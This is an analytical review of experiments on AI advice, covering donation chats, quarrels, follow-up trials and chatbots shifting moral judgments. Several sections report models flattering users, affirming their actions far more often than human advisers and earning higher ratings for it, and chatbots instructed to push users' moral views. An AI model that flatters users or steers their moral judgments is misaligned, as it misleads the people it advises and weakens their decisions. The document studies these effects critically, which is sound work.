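In most of these experiments, the researchers decided which side the adviser would take. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) let the advisers decide. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some participants discussed the question in a live text chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no conversation. The researchers promised that the money was real and that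 they would not deceive anyone about the adviser. After exclusions, the sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

| Condition | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Another person | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| No advice | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences between these averages was significant, but people rated the AI much more highly than human advisers. On a seven-point scale, they gave it 5.64 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.35 for the humans. They also found it more rational and convincing, and thought its advice was better, with large effect sizes of about 0.9 or more. They said it had changed their minds slightly more than the humans had.

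The AI also wrote more, averaging 525 words per conversation compared with 64.5 for human advisers. It was more likely to give facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. It was also more agreeable, affirming what the user was doing in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. The AI never openly challenged a user, and human advisers did so in only 3 percent of conversations.

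Only 64 percent of the people who chatted with a human believed that they had, which is a flaw in the comparison. Maier and colleagues repeated the main analyses using only those who believed this, and the results for donations were the same.

When Maier and colleagues put the donation question to GPT-5.5 directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts, whether they asked it to decide or to advise. In the live chats, it suggested a specific amount 64 percent of the time, averaging £36.7. Human advisers who named an amount suggested almost the same, £35.9. Maier and colleagues attribute the difference between £97 and £36.7 to the model accommodating the user's perspective. Testing GPT-5.5 only on its direct answers would therefore not have measured the advice that real users received.

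### How to interpret the null result

A null result is a failure to find a significant difference. The true difference may be tiny, or the study may have been too imprecise to detect a large one. To tell which, readers need the confidence interval for the difference, which they can estimate here from the intervals for the two averages. The margin of error is about £3.9 for the AI group and £4.15 for the unaided group. Because the groups are independent, the margin for the difference is

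√(3.9² + 4.15²) ≈ £5.7

The difference is 25.8 − 30.4, or −£4.6, with a 95 percent interval from about −£10.3 to £1.1. Relative to the unaided average, that range runs from a fall of a third to a rise of 4 percent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that chatting with GPT-5.5 does not make people much more generous, but it does not rule out that it makes them less generous. The paper's full title says that neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour", a stronger claim than the data support.

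Maier and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For AI advice compared with no advice, it was 2.37 in favour of no effect. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 70 percent confident that there is no effect, which leaves plenty of doubt. That figure also depends on the effect sizes the alternative hypothesis predicts. Maier and colleagues used a common default, which gives even odds that the effect is larger than 0.71 standard deviations, or about £17 here. Few people would expect a four-minute chat to change donations by that much. An alternative that predicted smaller effects would have weakened the support for no effect.

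To show that advice makes no practical difference, researchers would have to decide in advance on the smallest difference that matters, perhaps £3, and then find that the confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −£3 and £3.

Maier and colleagues could also get more precision from the same number of people. Participants who received advice first stated how much they planned to give, and these plans accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in their final donations. Adjusting for the plans removes much of the noise when comparing AI with human advice, and they still found no significant difference. But they did not ask the unaided group for a plan, so they could not make this adjustment when comparing advice with no advice. That comparison also mixes the effect of advice with any effect of stating a plan, which might change the final donation by itself.

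An average close to zero can also hide large changes that cancel out. After talking to the AI, one person gave £96 less than planned and another gave £73 less. Among those who talked to a person, one gave £97 less and another gave £72 more. As in the third study by Landes and colleagues, no group answered twice without a conversation in between, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway.

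The result does not contradict the experiments in which advice had large effects. Krügel and colleagues, for example, gave people advice firmly on one side or the other and measured how far it could sway them, whereas Maier and colleagues measured the effect of an adviser that nobody had told to take a side and that mostly went along with the user. AI text can affect donations when someone designs it to. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), appeals written by language models received an average of 52.7 percent of the money that participants donated, slightly more than appeals written by people. However, participants might have favoured the AI's appeals without giving more overall.

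The null result also does not show that advice affects what people say more than what they do, because both the advice and the stakes differed. A direct test would give everyone the same advice about the same £97 and tell a randomly chosen half that the money was imaginary.

### Whether a larger donation is a better decision

Suppose that a larger study confirmed that people give £4.6 less after talking to an AI. If the value of a decision is the amount of money that reaches the charity, talking to the AI made decisions worse by £4.6 per person, and the best advice would be GPT-5.5's direct answer, to give away everything. A utilitarian might agree if the money would do far more good buying mosquito nets than it would if the participant kept it. But many people think that giving to charity is admirable but not required. On their view, someone who keeps the whole £97 has done nothing wrong,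 so lower donations don't necessarily mean worse decisions.

The same change can also be better for one person and worse for another. Imagine that two participants each plan to give £50 but give only £10 after a chat, one because she realised she was behind on her rent and the other because he heard that he deserved a treat. Many judges would approve of the first change and regret the second, but both would appear in the data as a fall of £40. Researchers would need to know about each person's finances and reasons to tell them apart.

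The AI may even have improved the quality of people's deliberation. People asked it more factual and ethical questions than they asked human advisers, and it gave them more information about the charity. A person who learns what a mosquito net costs and still gives £25 has made a better-informed decision than someone who chose £25 because it sounded decent. Maier and colleagues asked people to rate the advice but did not test what they learned from it.

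An evaluator could avoid much of this disagreement by asking participants to divide £97 between two charities that distribute identical nets in the same region, one at twice the cost per net. A utilitarian and someone who regards charity as optional would probably agree that the money should go to the cheaper one. Both could therefore count it as an improvement if people with an AI adviser gave that charity more than unaided people did, even if they disagreed about how much anyone ought to give.

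## Testing effects on personal conflicts

People who ask a chatbot for moral advice may be wondering whether they owe a sister an apology; most are not dividing a lottery prize with a charity. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026) tests what happens when the chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel. This paper is separate from the study that sorted users' prompts. It compares the advice of 11 models with advice from people, then reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US participants.

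### How often chatbots side with the user

The models included GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, in versions from 2025 or earlier. Cheng and colleagues gave them 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as a plan to lie about when some documents were sent. In all 2,000 Reddit posts, someone had described a personal conflict and strangers had judged them to be in the wrong. For the advice requests and the statements, another language model then sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated

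Endorsement rate = replies that approve / (replies that approve + replies that disapprove)

People affirmed the user's actions in 39 percent of the advice requests, while the models did so in about 87 percent. The models also sided with the poster in 51 percent of the Reddit conflicts and endorsed 47 percent of the harmful actions. The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, but this seems to be a gap in percentage points. On the advice requests, the models affirmed users' actions more than twice as often as people did.

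The rate at which humans excused the poster in the Reddit conflicts was zero, but only because the researchers had selected posts where Reddit had judged against the poster. A new group of people would surely have excused some of these posters.

The endorsement rate also leaves out the roughly seven in ten replies that neither clearly approve nor clearly disapprove. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the breakdown for the advice requests. People explicitly approved in 12 percent of all their replies and disapproved in 19 percent, while the models approved in 25 percent and disapproved in 3 percent. The models approved about twice as often as people did, but the gap in disapproval was larger.

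Newer models still flatter users on moral questions, by a somewhat different measure. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise in 42 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses on moral reasoning, 54 percent of GPT-5.4's and 68 percent of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Claude's rate on economics questions was 1.3 percent.

### Three experiments on quarrels

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. In one, a man tells his parents at a family Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage, and his sister-in-law finds out. Reddit users had blamed the poster in all four cases, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the Reddit users. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone, and the second varied whether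 it supposedly came from an AI or a person.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a personal conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Both versions of the chatbot were GPT-4o, but one was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

Everyone then rated how right or wrong their own behaviour had been, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated three statements about repairing the relationship: "I should apologize for what happened", "I should do something after this incident to make it better", and "I should change certain aspects of myself" to prevent a repeat. The researchers averaged these three ratings. The table shows how much the flattering version changed the ratings compared with the disapproving one, with 95 percent confidence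 intervals.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

Cheng and colleagues also give these changes as percentages. In the live chat, people felt 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair after flattering responses than after disapproving ones. Percentages are awkward here because they depend on the scale starting at 1. If the same seven answers were numbered 0 to 6, the 25 percent would become 33. In standard deviations, the live-chat effects are roughly 0.6 for feeling right and 0.26 for repair, conventionally considered medium and small. Average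 willingness to repair was about 4.9 after the disapproving chat and 4.4 after the flattering one, so even the flattered group leaned slightly towards making amends.

Neither a warm tone nor the label "AI" or "human" made a detectable difference to these two outcomes. The content of the replies may matter more. In the live chats, fewer than a tenth of the flattering chatbot's messages raised the other person's point of view, while the disapproving chatbot raised it much more often. This comparison was exploratory, and the experiment did not separately vary the verdict and whether the chatbot raised the other person's point of view.

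### Closer to ordinary advice, but still short of a decision

The live chat resembles ordinary use more than the trolley experiments do, because participants described a real relationship in their own words and could argue with the replies. The flattering version was also realistic. When the researchers gave the same conversations to the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5, both endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the flattering version's than to the disapproving one's. The experiment therefore tests a kind of advice people were actually getting, whereas an AI trained to encourage lying about a die roll mainly shows that someone could build a harmful adviser.

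Participant selection is also less worrying than in the first ChatGPT trolley experiment. Of the 1,713 people recruited for the live chat, 881 dropped out of the sample because they had no conflict like the four examples given. They left before the chat began, so their absence limits which conflicts the result covers but does not bias the comparison between the two chatbots.

The effect on repair was much smaller for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones. People may hold firmer views about their own lives, or may have settled the conflict long before. The researchers also chose relatively minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, so the effect could be larger or smaller for serious ones.

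Cheng and colleagues call the outcome an intention to repair, but each of the three statements is about what the participant "should" do. A person can agree that they should apologise without planning to. The ratings therefore measure a moral judgment, which comes before any decision or consequence for the friendship. The closest thing to behaviour was a message that participants in the imagined conflicts had to write to the other person. Among those who had read the disapproving reply, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read the flattering one. But nobody received the messages, and participants were told to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong.

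The researchers could have counted real apologies in a follow-up a month later, but only with a different design. For good ethical reasons, they told participants at the end of the study that the chatbot's opinion had been assigned in advance, so any later apology would reflect this disclosure as well as the advice.

Like the first ChatGPT trolley experiment, these experiments had no unaided group, so they can't show how much of each difference came from flattery and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, explaining that people often took neutral replies as approval. That is a fair reason not to rely on a neutral chatbot, but a group that answered the questions without any chat would have avoided the problem.

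The chatbot and the researchers had only the user's account of the conflict, so they could not find out whether the other person wanted an apology or would have told a very different story.

### When an apology would be a mistake

Willingness to apologise is a good standard only if the person has something to apologise for. In one example that Cheng and colleagues used to prompt people's memories, someone's partner was upset that they had gone to an ex's art show without saying so. Two invented people, Claire and Maya, could both say this had happened to them.

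Claire had promised to tell her partner if she saw her ex. She went to the show, said she was working late, and a photograph revealed the lie. Almost anyone would say she owes him an apology. Suppose she would have rated the repair statements 6 without advice, but a flattering chatbot lowers her rating to 5. The advice made her judgment worse by the standard that people should make amends when they have lied to someone they love.

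Maya's partner reads her messages and shouts at her when she sees friends. She went to the show without telling him because she was afraid of another scene. Suppose she also starts at 6, because he has spent a year persuading her that everything is her fault, and the same chatbot lowers her rating to 5. That is an improvement, but probably too small. The disapproving chatbot, which was instructed in advance to treat her conduct as unjustified, might have led her to go back to him determined to change herself.

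The results would show a one-point fall for each woman. The first two experiments partly avoid this problem because Reddit had blamed the poster in every case, though some of its verdicts are debatable. In one such case, a mother tells her sister off for getting angry with a 16-year-old who refused to cook dinner. The live chat has no verdicts. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers deliberately looked for ambiguous conflicts, in which reasonable arguments could support either side. This ambiguity makes it easier to change people's minds but harder to tell which changes are improvements.

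The three statements also depend on fault to different degrees. Someone who did nothing wrong may still be wise to "do something" about a quarrel, such as ringing a hurt friend, and can be sorry for causing pain without accepting blame. The statement about changing oneself assumes a fault that Maya doesn't have, so reporting the three answers separately would help.

A better test would classify people before they received any advice. Researchers could collect accounts from both parties to a conflict and show them to ten raters who don't know which chatbot anyone will use. A case would go into the "at fault" or "mistreated" group if at least eight raters agreed on that description of the participant. The researchers would then randomly assign advice within each group. The next table gives invented results for willingness to repair, with equal numbers of people in the two groups.

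| Adviser | People at fault | Mistreated people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Always takes the user's side | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Always blames the user | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Judges each case correctly | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

If more repair is always better, the adviser that blames everybody wins, and the one that judges correctly appears to do nothing. A more useful score is

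Discrimination = change among people at fault − change among mistreated people

The score is zero for the adviser that always flatters and for the one that always blames. For the adviser that judges correctly, it is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. The score still depends on the moral premise that people should make amends when they are at fault and shouldn't take the blame when they are not, but few people would reject that.

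If a study recruits both parties, the couples who agree to take part are likely to be on decent terms, and asking Maya's partner for his side could put her in danger. An easier first step would be to rerun the imagined conflicts with posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster not at fault. The 2025 version's data already included such posts.

### Whether Reddit is a fair comparison

The comparison between models and people has attracted more criticism than the experiments have. Maier and colleagues object that the human advice came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where they say the norm is to be argumentative. The human reply did come from a Reddit forum for 2,988 of the 3,027 advice requests, and professional columnists wrote the other 39.

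The evidence that Redditors are argumentative is weaker. Maier and colleagues cite *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which examines what people reward when they choose between two replies. On Reddit, giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised a reply's chance of being chosen by 8 percentage points, and using slang or informal language raised it by 7. That fits a forum that likes bluntness. But the largest of the four Reddit effects listed, at 10 points, was for offering anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance. None of the four involves arguing with the person who asked.

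Blunt advice can also favour the person asking. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) examined 153 relationship posts about problems such as abuse or infidelity, where at least 70 percent of the relevant Reddit comments leaned towards leaving. The top comments scored 0.87 on a measure of advice to leave, while four language models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. Reddit commenters are more willing than chatbots to tell people what to do, which could give someone like Maya more support.

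A second objection is that people flatter each other too. In *Do we advise as one likes?* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), participants advised a partner on whether properties were worth more or less than a stated price, both before and after seeing the partner's opinion, which the researchers had invented. Their advice shifted towards that opinion. In a second study, 62 participants were paid for accuracy but still shifted towards wrong opinions, though less than towards right ones. Participants also kept more of their shift when they went on advising the same partner than when they expected a new one, which suggests that they were partly trying to please.

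The size of this bias may not carry over from house prices to personal conflicts. Still, the bias suggests that a stranger on the internet is an unusually independent adviser, since a friend who will see the person again may well be more agreeable.

In a July 2026 letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but doubts the baseline. Meng argues that highly rated comments and expert replies may not reflect real social interactions, and that humans are also likely to be sycophantic (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng adds that less sycophantic chatbots might seem less empathetic.

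In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues reply that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They say no single comparison fits, because users treat the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because many users expect neutrality. They also report that the finding held when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit. They write that it "remains an open question" whether the finding would hold in a comparison with advice from friends and family.

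The reply answers the complaint about Reddit fairly well, and so does the experiment on donation chats, in which live human advisers affirmed the user far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Other researchers have avoided human baselines. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares what seven models tell a user with their independent judgments, and finds that they tend to soften or withhold criticism when answering the user. *ELEPHANT*, a test of 11 models, presents moral conflicts from either side and finds that models affirm whichever side the user takes. Both parties can hardly be entirely right, so at least some of that approval must be mistaken.

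Another objection is that some reported flattery may be good manners. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) rewrote human replies to sound more receptive (more open to the other person's view) while keeping their conclusions. Measures of social sycophancy then classed the replies as more sycophantic. This objection matters less for the three experiments, because the two versions gave opposite verdicts and a warm tone had no detectable effect on how right participants felt or on repair.

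These disputes about baselines don't affect the differences measured in the experiments, which compare one AI reply with another. But in the imagined conflicts, Reddit's verdict is the reason for thinking that participants should have apologised. Anyone who distrusts Reddit's verdicts therefore has less reason to believe that the flattering reply made people's judgments worse.

### Higher ratings, less repair

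People liked the flattering chatbot more. In the live chat, they rated its replies 0.46 points higher for quality on the seven-point scale and said they were more likely to use it again, by 0.61 points. They also rated it higher for competence (by 0.43 points) and moral integrity (by 0.45), on a scale from 0 to 7. But these same users were less willing to repair the conflict, by 0.49 points.

A company that tested these two chatbots on user ratings, or on whether people planned to return, would therefore release the flattering one. If the users were mostly at fault, the company would have picked the chatbot that made the users' judgments worse. Asking users whether the chatbot was fair would not have helped much either. In their written comments, 7 percent of people with the flattering version and 8 percent with the disapproving one called it objective or unbiased without being asked.

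The gap in satisfaction may be smaller if the flattering chatbot is compared with a better alternative. The other chatbot was instructed to find the user's conduct unacceptable, so it is not surprising that people preferred one that did not. The experiment can't show whether they would also prefer flattery to an adviser that listened, saw merit on both sides and then said that they owed their friend an apology. In a preregistered experiment by Isley and colleagues, people preferred the more receptive of two replies that reached the same conclusion, and expected users to be more likely to listen to it. An adviser might therefore get better ratings by changing its manner without changing its verdict.

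Evaluators can test this by holding the verdict fixed while varying the tone, and by reporting satisfaction separately from the moral outcome. A low rating doesn't prove the advice was good, because while Claire might dislike the disapproving chatbot for being right about her, Maya would dislike it for being wrong.

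## Following people for weeks after the advice

A survey straight after a chat can only record what people think at that moment. Researchers who return weeks later can also find out whether people acted on the advice, what came of it and whether any change of mind lasted. Claire, who lied to her partner about going to an ex's art show, might agree right after the chat that she owes him an apology. If researchers ask her again at the end of the month, they can find out whether she apologised and how the two of them are getting on.

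### A trial with a follow-up

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a randomised trial of personal advice from GPT-4o (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The 2,302 participants, broadly representative of UK adults, each talked to the model for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The model's instructions for these groups differed in how much they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific steps, and whether they included the person's own details and questionnaire answers, with one group for each combination. The ninth group, the control, chatted about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, 2,190 participants came back for a second survey.

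Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group. The 95 percent Bayesian interval for the difference is 10 to 22 percentage points, which means the true difference has a 95 percent probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right. Giving the AI model personal details raised the rate from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. The other two instructions made no clear difference.

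Only some of these decisions were moral. To help people choose a problem, the researchers gave them a list of questions. The relationships questions included "Have you done things to hurt others that you might regret?", but the health questions were about sleep, smoking and weight. The researchers sorted the conversations into ten topics, none of which was ethics, so the trial gives no separate rate for moral advice. None of the eight sets of instructions told the model to consider anyone's interests except the user's.

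The rates also depend on people's own reports. Someone the model told to sleep more could go to bed early once and truthfully say they had followed the advice. Others may have said they followed it because they thought the researchers wanted to hear that.

Even an accurate rate of following would not show how many people acted because of the advice. A woman who already planned to speak to her manager counts as a follower if GPT-4o advised her to do so, even though the advice changed nothing. To find out how many people would have acted anyway, the trial would have needed a group with the same kinds of problem and no chat. The hobby group cannot fill this role because GPT-4o gave it different advice, and taking up a suggestion about board games is not much like confronting a manager.

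Luettgau and colleagues are concerned that people did not become more cautious as the stakes rose. More than 60 percent said they had followed advice that GPT-4o, used separately as a grader, rated as high-stakes. This is a problem only if that advice was bad, and there is little sign that it was. A safety filter checked every reply and replaced those it judged harmful, and a later review found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09 percent of all the replies GPT-4o had produced. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about how often people would follow bad advice, which an evaluator must know to estimate selective following.

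### How people felt afterwards

The researchers combined 90 questionnaire items about mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life into one well-being score. One unit on this score is roughly one standard deviation. Just after the chat, the change in the score was 0.09 lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group (95 percent interval, 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the follow-up, it was 0.02 lower (95 percent interval, 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher).

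The paper's abstract says that personal advice temporarily reduced well-being, but its discussion suggests that a chat about hobbies temporarily raised it. Either explanation fits the difference between the groups. A group with no chat would have shown how people's scores change when they answer the questions twice.

This null result is much more precise than the one for donations after a chat with GPT-5.5. If talking over a problem with GPT-4o made people happier in the following weeks than talking about hobbies did, the average benefit was probably below 0.04 standard deviations, which is tiny. The share of people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety got markedly worse was also similar in every group. But the score is so broad that even a very good decision might hardly affect it. If someone apologised to her brother after years of silence, her other answers would still depend on her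 back pain, her job and how she slept.

### Why comparing followers with non-followers misleads

Not everyone followed the advice. Well-being improved more among people who followed it than among those who did not, though this difference may not be an effect of following the advice. The table shows the differences with 95 percent intervals.

| Group | Just after the chat | Two to three weeks later |
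|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Hobbies | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

Followers gained no more in the personal-advice groups than in the hobby group, and possibly less, which is evidence against the idea that people felt better because the advice had helped with their problems. The scores in the first column are stronger evidence against it. The researchers took them minutes after the chat, before anyone could have followed the advice, and the people who later followed it were already ahead. So at least part of the gap between followers and non-followers must come from differences between the people, or in how they experienced the chat.

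An invented example shows how such a gap can arise even when advice does nothing. Suppose that 50 people in 100 are going through a good spell. Their well-being rises by 0.25 whatever they do, and 45 of them have the energy to follow the advice. The well-being of the other 50 doesn't change, and 30 of them follow the advice. Overall, 75 percent follow the advice, about the same as in the trial. The average improvement is 45 × 0.25 / 75 = 0.15 among followers and 5 × 0.25 / 25 = 0.05 among non-followers. The gap of 0.10 is almost as large as the trial's.

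Luettgau and colleagues recognise this problem. They suggest that motivated people may both follow advice more and feel better for other reasons, and that the same people may be inclined to report both. People's own ratings of the advice have the same weakness. Followers rated it about one point higher out of five than non-followers did for making them feel better, but the difference was equally large in the hobby group.

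Researchers can avoid the error by comparing everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to another, whether or not they followed the advice. In this trial, that comparison gives the difference of 0.02 at the follow-up. It measures the effect of having the conversation, but random assignment doesn't support a conclusion about the effect of following the advice.

### Measuring whether a change of mind lasts

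Advice on one decision might also change how people judge later cases. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested this with two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to reason as a deontologist, from moral rules, and the other as a utilitarian. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and judged it again. Two weeks later, they judged the same dilemmas a third time, alone.

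People may accept harm for the greater good because they care more about consequences or because they mind causing harm less. A simple count of how often they accept it would mix up these two reasons. Lyu and colleagues separated them with process dissociation, which compares dilemmas in which concern for consequences and reluctance to cause harm favor the same choice with dilemmas in which they conflict.

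In an example from *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020), a driver can avoid hitting a mother and her child only by swerving into someone else. In one version, the driver would hit an elderly woman, so a utilitarian would swerve, but a rule against harming people forbids it. In the other, the driver would hit a group of children, so both utilitarianism and the rule forbid swerving.

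The method assumes that a concern for the best outcome settles a person's answer with probability U. When it does not, an aversion to causing harm settles the answer with probability D. When neither does, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations for the probability of rejecting it:

P(reject when the principles agree) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject when they conflict) = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second from the first gives U, and the second then gives D:

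U = P(reject when they agree) − P(reject when they conflict)

D = P(reject when they conflict) / (1 − U)

Suppose one person rejects harm in 90 percent of the cases where both principles forbid it and in 50 percent of the cases where they conflict. Then U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D = 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. If a second person rejects harm in 50 percent of both kinds of case, U = 0 and D = 0.5. Both people accept harm in half of the conflict cases, so they would look equally utilitarian in a simple count. But the second person is as willing to cause harm when it makes things worse as when it makes things better.

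Lyu and colleagues report the scores in standardised form, so a negative score is simply below average.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological (D) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian (U) | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological (D) | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian (U) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

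Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle and had no significant effect on the other score. Two weeks later, the groups still differed by d = 0.53 on the deontological score and d = 0.73 on the utilitarian one. The gap between the groups had shrunk by about a fifth on the utilitarian score and by about two fifths on the deontological one, from 0.90 to 0.52. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which seems fair for the utilitarian score but less so for the deontological one.

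Both d values are differences between the effects of two chatbots that argued for opposing principles. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it could not measure the effect of either chatbot compared with no advice.

The researchers conclude that participants internalised the arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, and two weeks is not long enough to forget a vivid story about a mother, a child and an oncoming car. Some may have remembered their earlier answers without becoming more utilitarian about other matters. The researchers could have tested this by using new dilemmas in the third session.

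### What the deontological score may include

Ludwig and colleagues consider the U score fairly well understood but the D score less clear. The D score may reflect an emotional aversion to doing harm, a considered belief in moral rules, or both. It may also reflect a less admirable reluctance to get involved. The choice in these dilemmas is always between acting to cause harm and doing nothing, so a person with that reluctance would reject every harmful action. That person would score U = 0 and D = 1, the same as someone who, on principle, never breaks the rule.

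*To kill or not to kill*, a review of such measures, describes a later method that deals with this, the CNI model. It separately estimates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and a general preference for inaction, which is possible because some of its dilemmas involve a norm that requires people to act. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research using the model, people under chronic stress had a stronger preference for inaction but no greater concern for norms. With process dissociation alone, they might have looked more principled.

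The second study by Lyu and colleagues tested whether the chatbots also affect views on policy. It assigned 274 US adults to the deontological chatbot, the utilitarian one or no chatbot. After judging the dilemmas, everyone rated 11 proposed policies from 1 to 7. Compared with the unaided group, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored higher on D (d = 0.77) and lower on U (d = −0.75). The utilitarian chatbot raised U (d = 0.67) and left D about the same.

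The researchers then estimated how much the change in each score affected people's support for the policies. Through the D score, the deontological chatbot lowered people's stated intention to vote for each of the 11 policies and their agreement with ten of them. The largest effect was about half a point, on a policy of full freedom of choice on abortion. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect on support for any policy through the U score.

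Abortion rights, gun restrictions, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists are an odd set of policies for one moral outlook to count against. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this pattern because each policy was described as new, and people anxious not to do wrong may prefer to leave things as they are. That explanation is plausible, but it suggests that the chatbot made people more reluctant to change anything, rather than more attached to moral rules. Researchers could check this by describing half of the policies as existing laws that the government plans to repeal.

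The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the D scores, so the policy estimates may not reflect an effect of D. Religious people, for example, might both score higher on D and oppose abortion for reasons unrelated to D. People also rated the policies in the same session as the chat, so the study does not show whether any effect on policy views lasted.

### Pushing ratings towards the middle

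Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report another shift that lasted two weeks. They asked 53 people, mostly students in their early twenties, to rate the immorality of events such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the events with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. Forty-seven returned after 14 to 16 days.

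When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on a nine-point scale and was 6.81 at the follow-up. For events people discussed with the neutral chatbot, it went from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38. By the follow-up, ratings had therefore fallen about half a point more with the lenient chatbot than with the neutral one. The chatbot also made people stricter about events they had first rated as minor, though only 26 of those who returned had such events to discuss.

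A weakness of the design is that the chatbot argued for leniency when a first rating was above the midpoint of five and for strictness when it was below. An extreme rating is often partly due to chance, and people who give one tend to give a more moderate rating the next time, even if no one tries to persuade them. This effect, regression to the mean, would move ratings in the same direction as the chatbot's arguments. The comparison events started near the middle, so they would show little of it. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out regression to the mean as the explanation. Choosing at random which way the chatbot argued would have removed the problem.

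They also say that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the ratings just after the chat and at the follow-up did not differ significantly. The lenient chatbot also did not significantly change how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers. A half-point shift in the ratings of a few events does not amount to a change in a person's moral values.

### Weeks of conversations

The studies so far followed people after a single session with a chatbot, but many users return to one repeatedly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults. Three groups had 12 conversations each, and each group used a different version of GPT-4o: one affirmed users' views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. A fourth group used no chatbot and answered only the first and last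 surveys. The conversations were about decisions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (an average of 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), though they spent about as much time with others. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal questions to the chatbot as to friends and family. The three chatbots did not differ in their effects on people's overall happiness.

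A more worrying result for moral decisions is that the sycophantic version gave advice that was more self-focused and less considerate of others, and people expressed stronger intentions to act on it. They may not act on those intentions, however. The fall in satisfaction is also ambiguous, because some participants may have become unfairly impatient with good friends, while others may have noticed that a friend treated them badly.

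Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people on single conversations about conflicts. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This result makes it more likely that disapproval, not only flattery, produced the difference in the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, though the two teams asked different questions.

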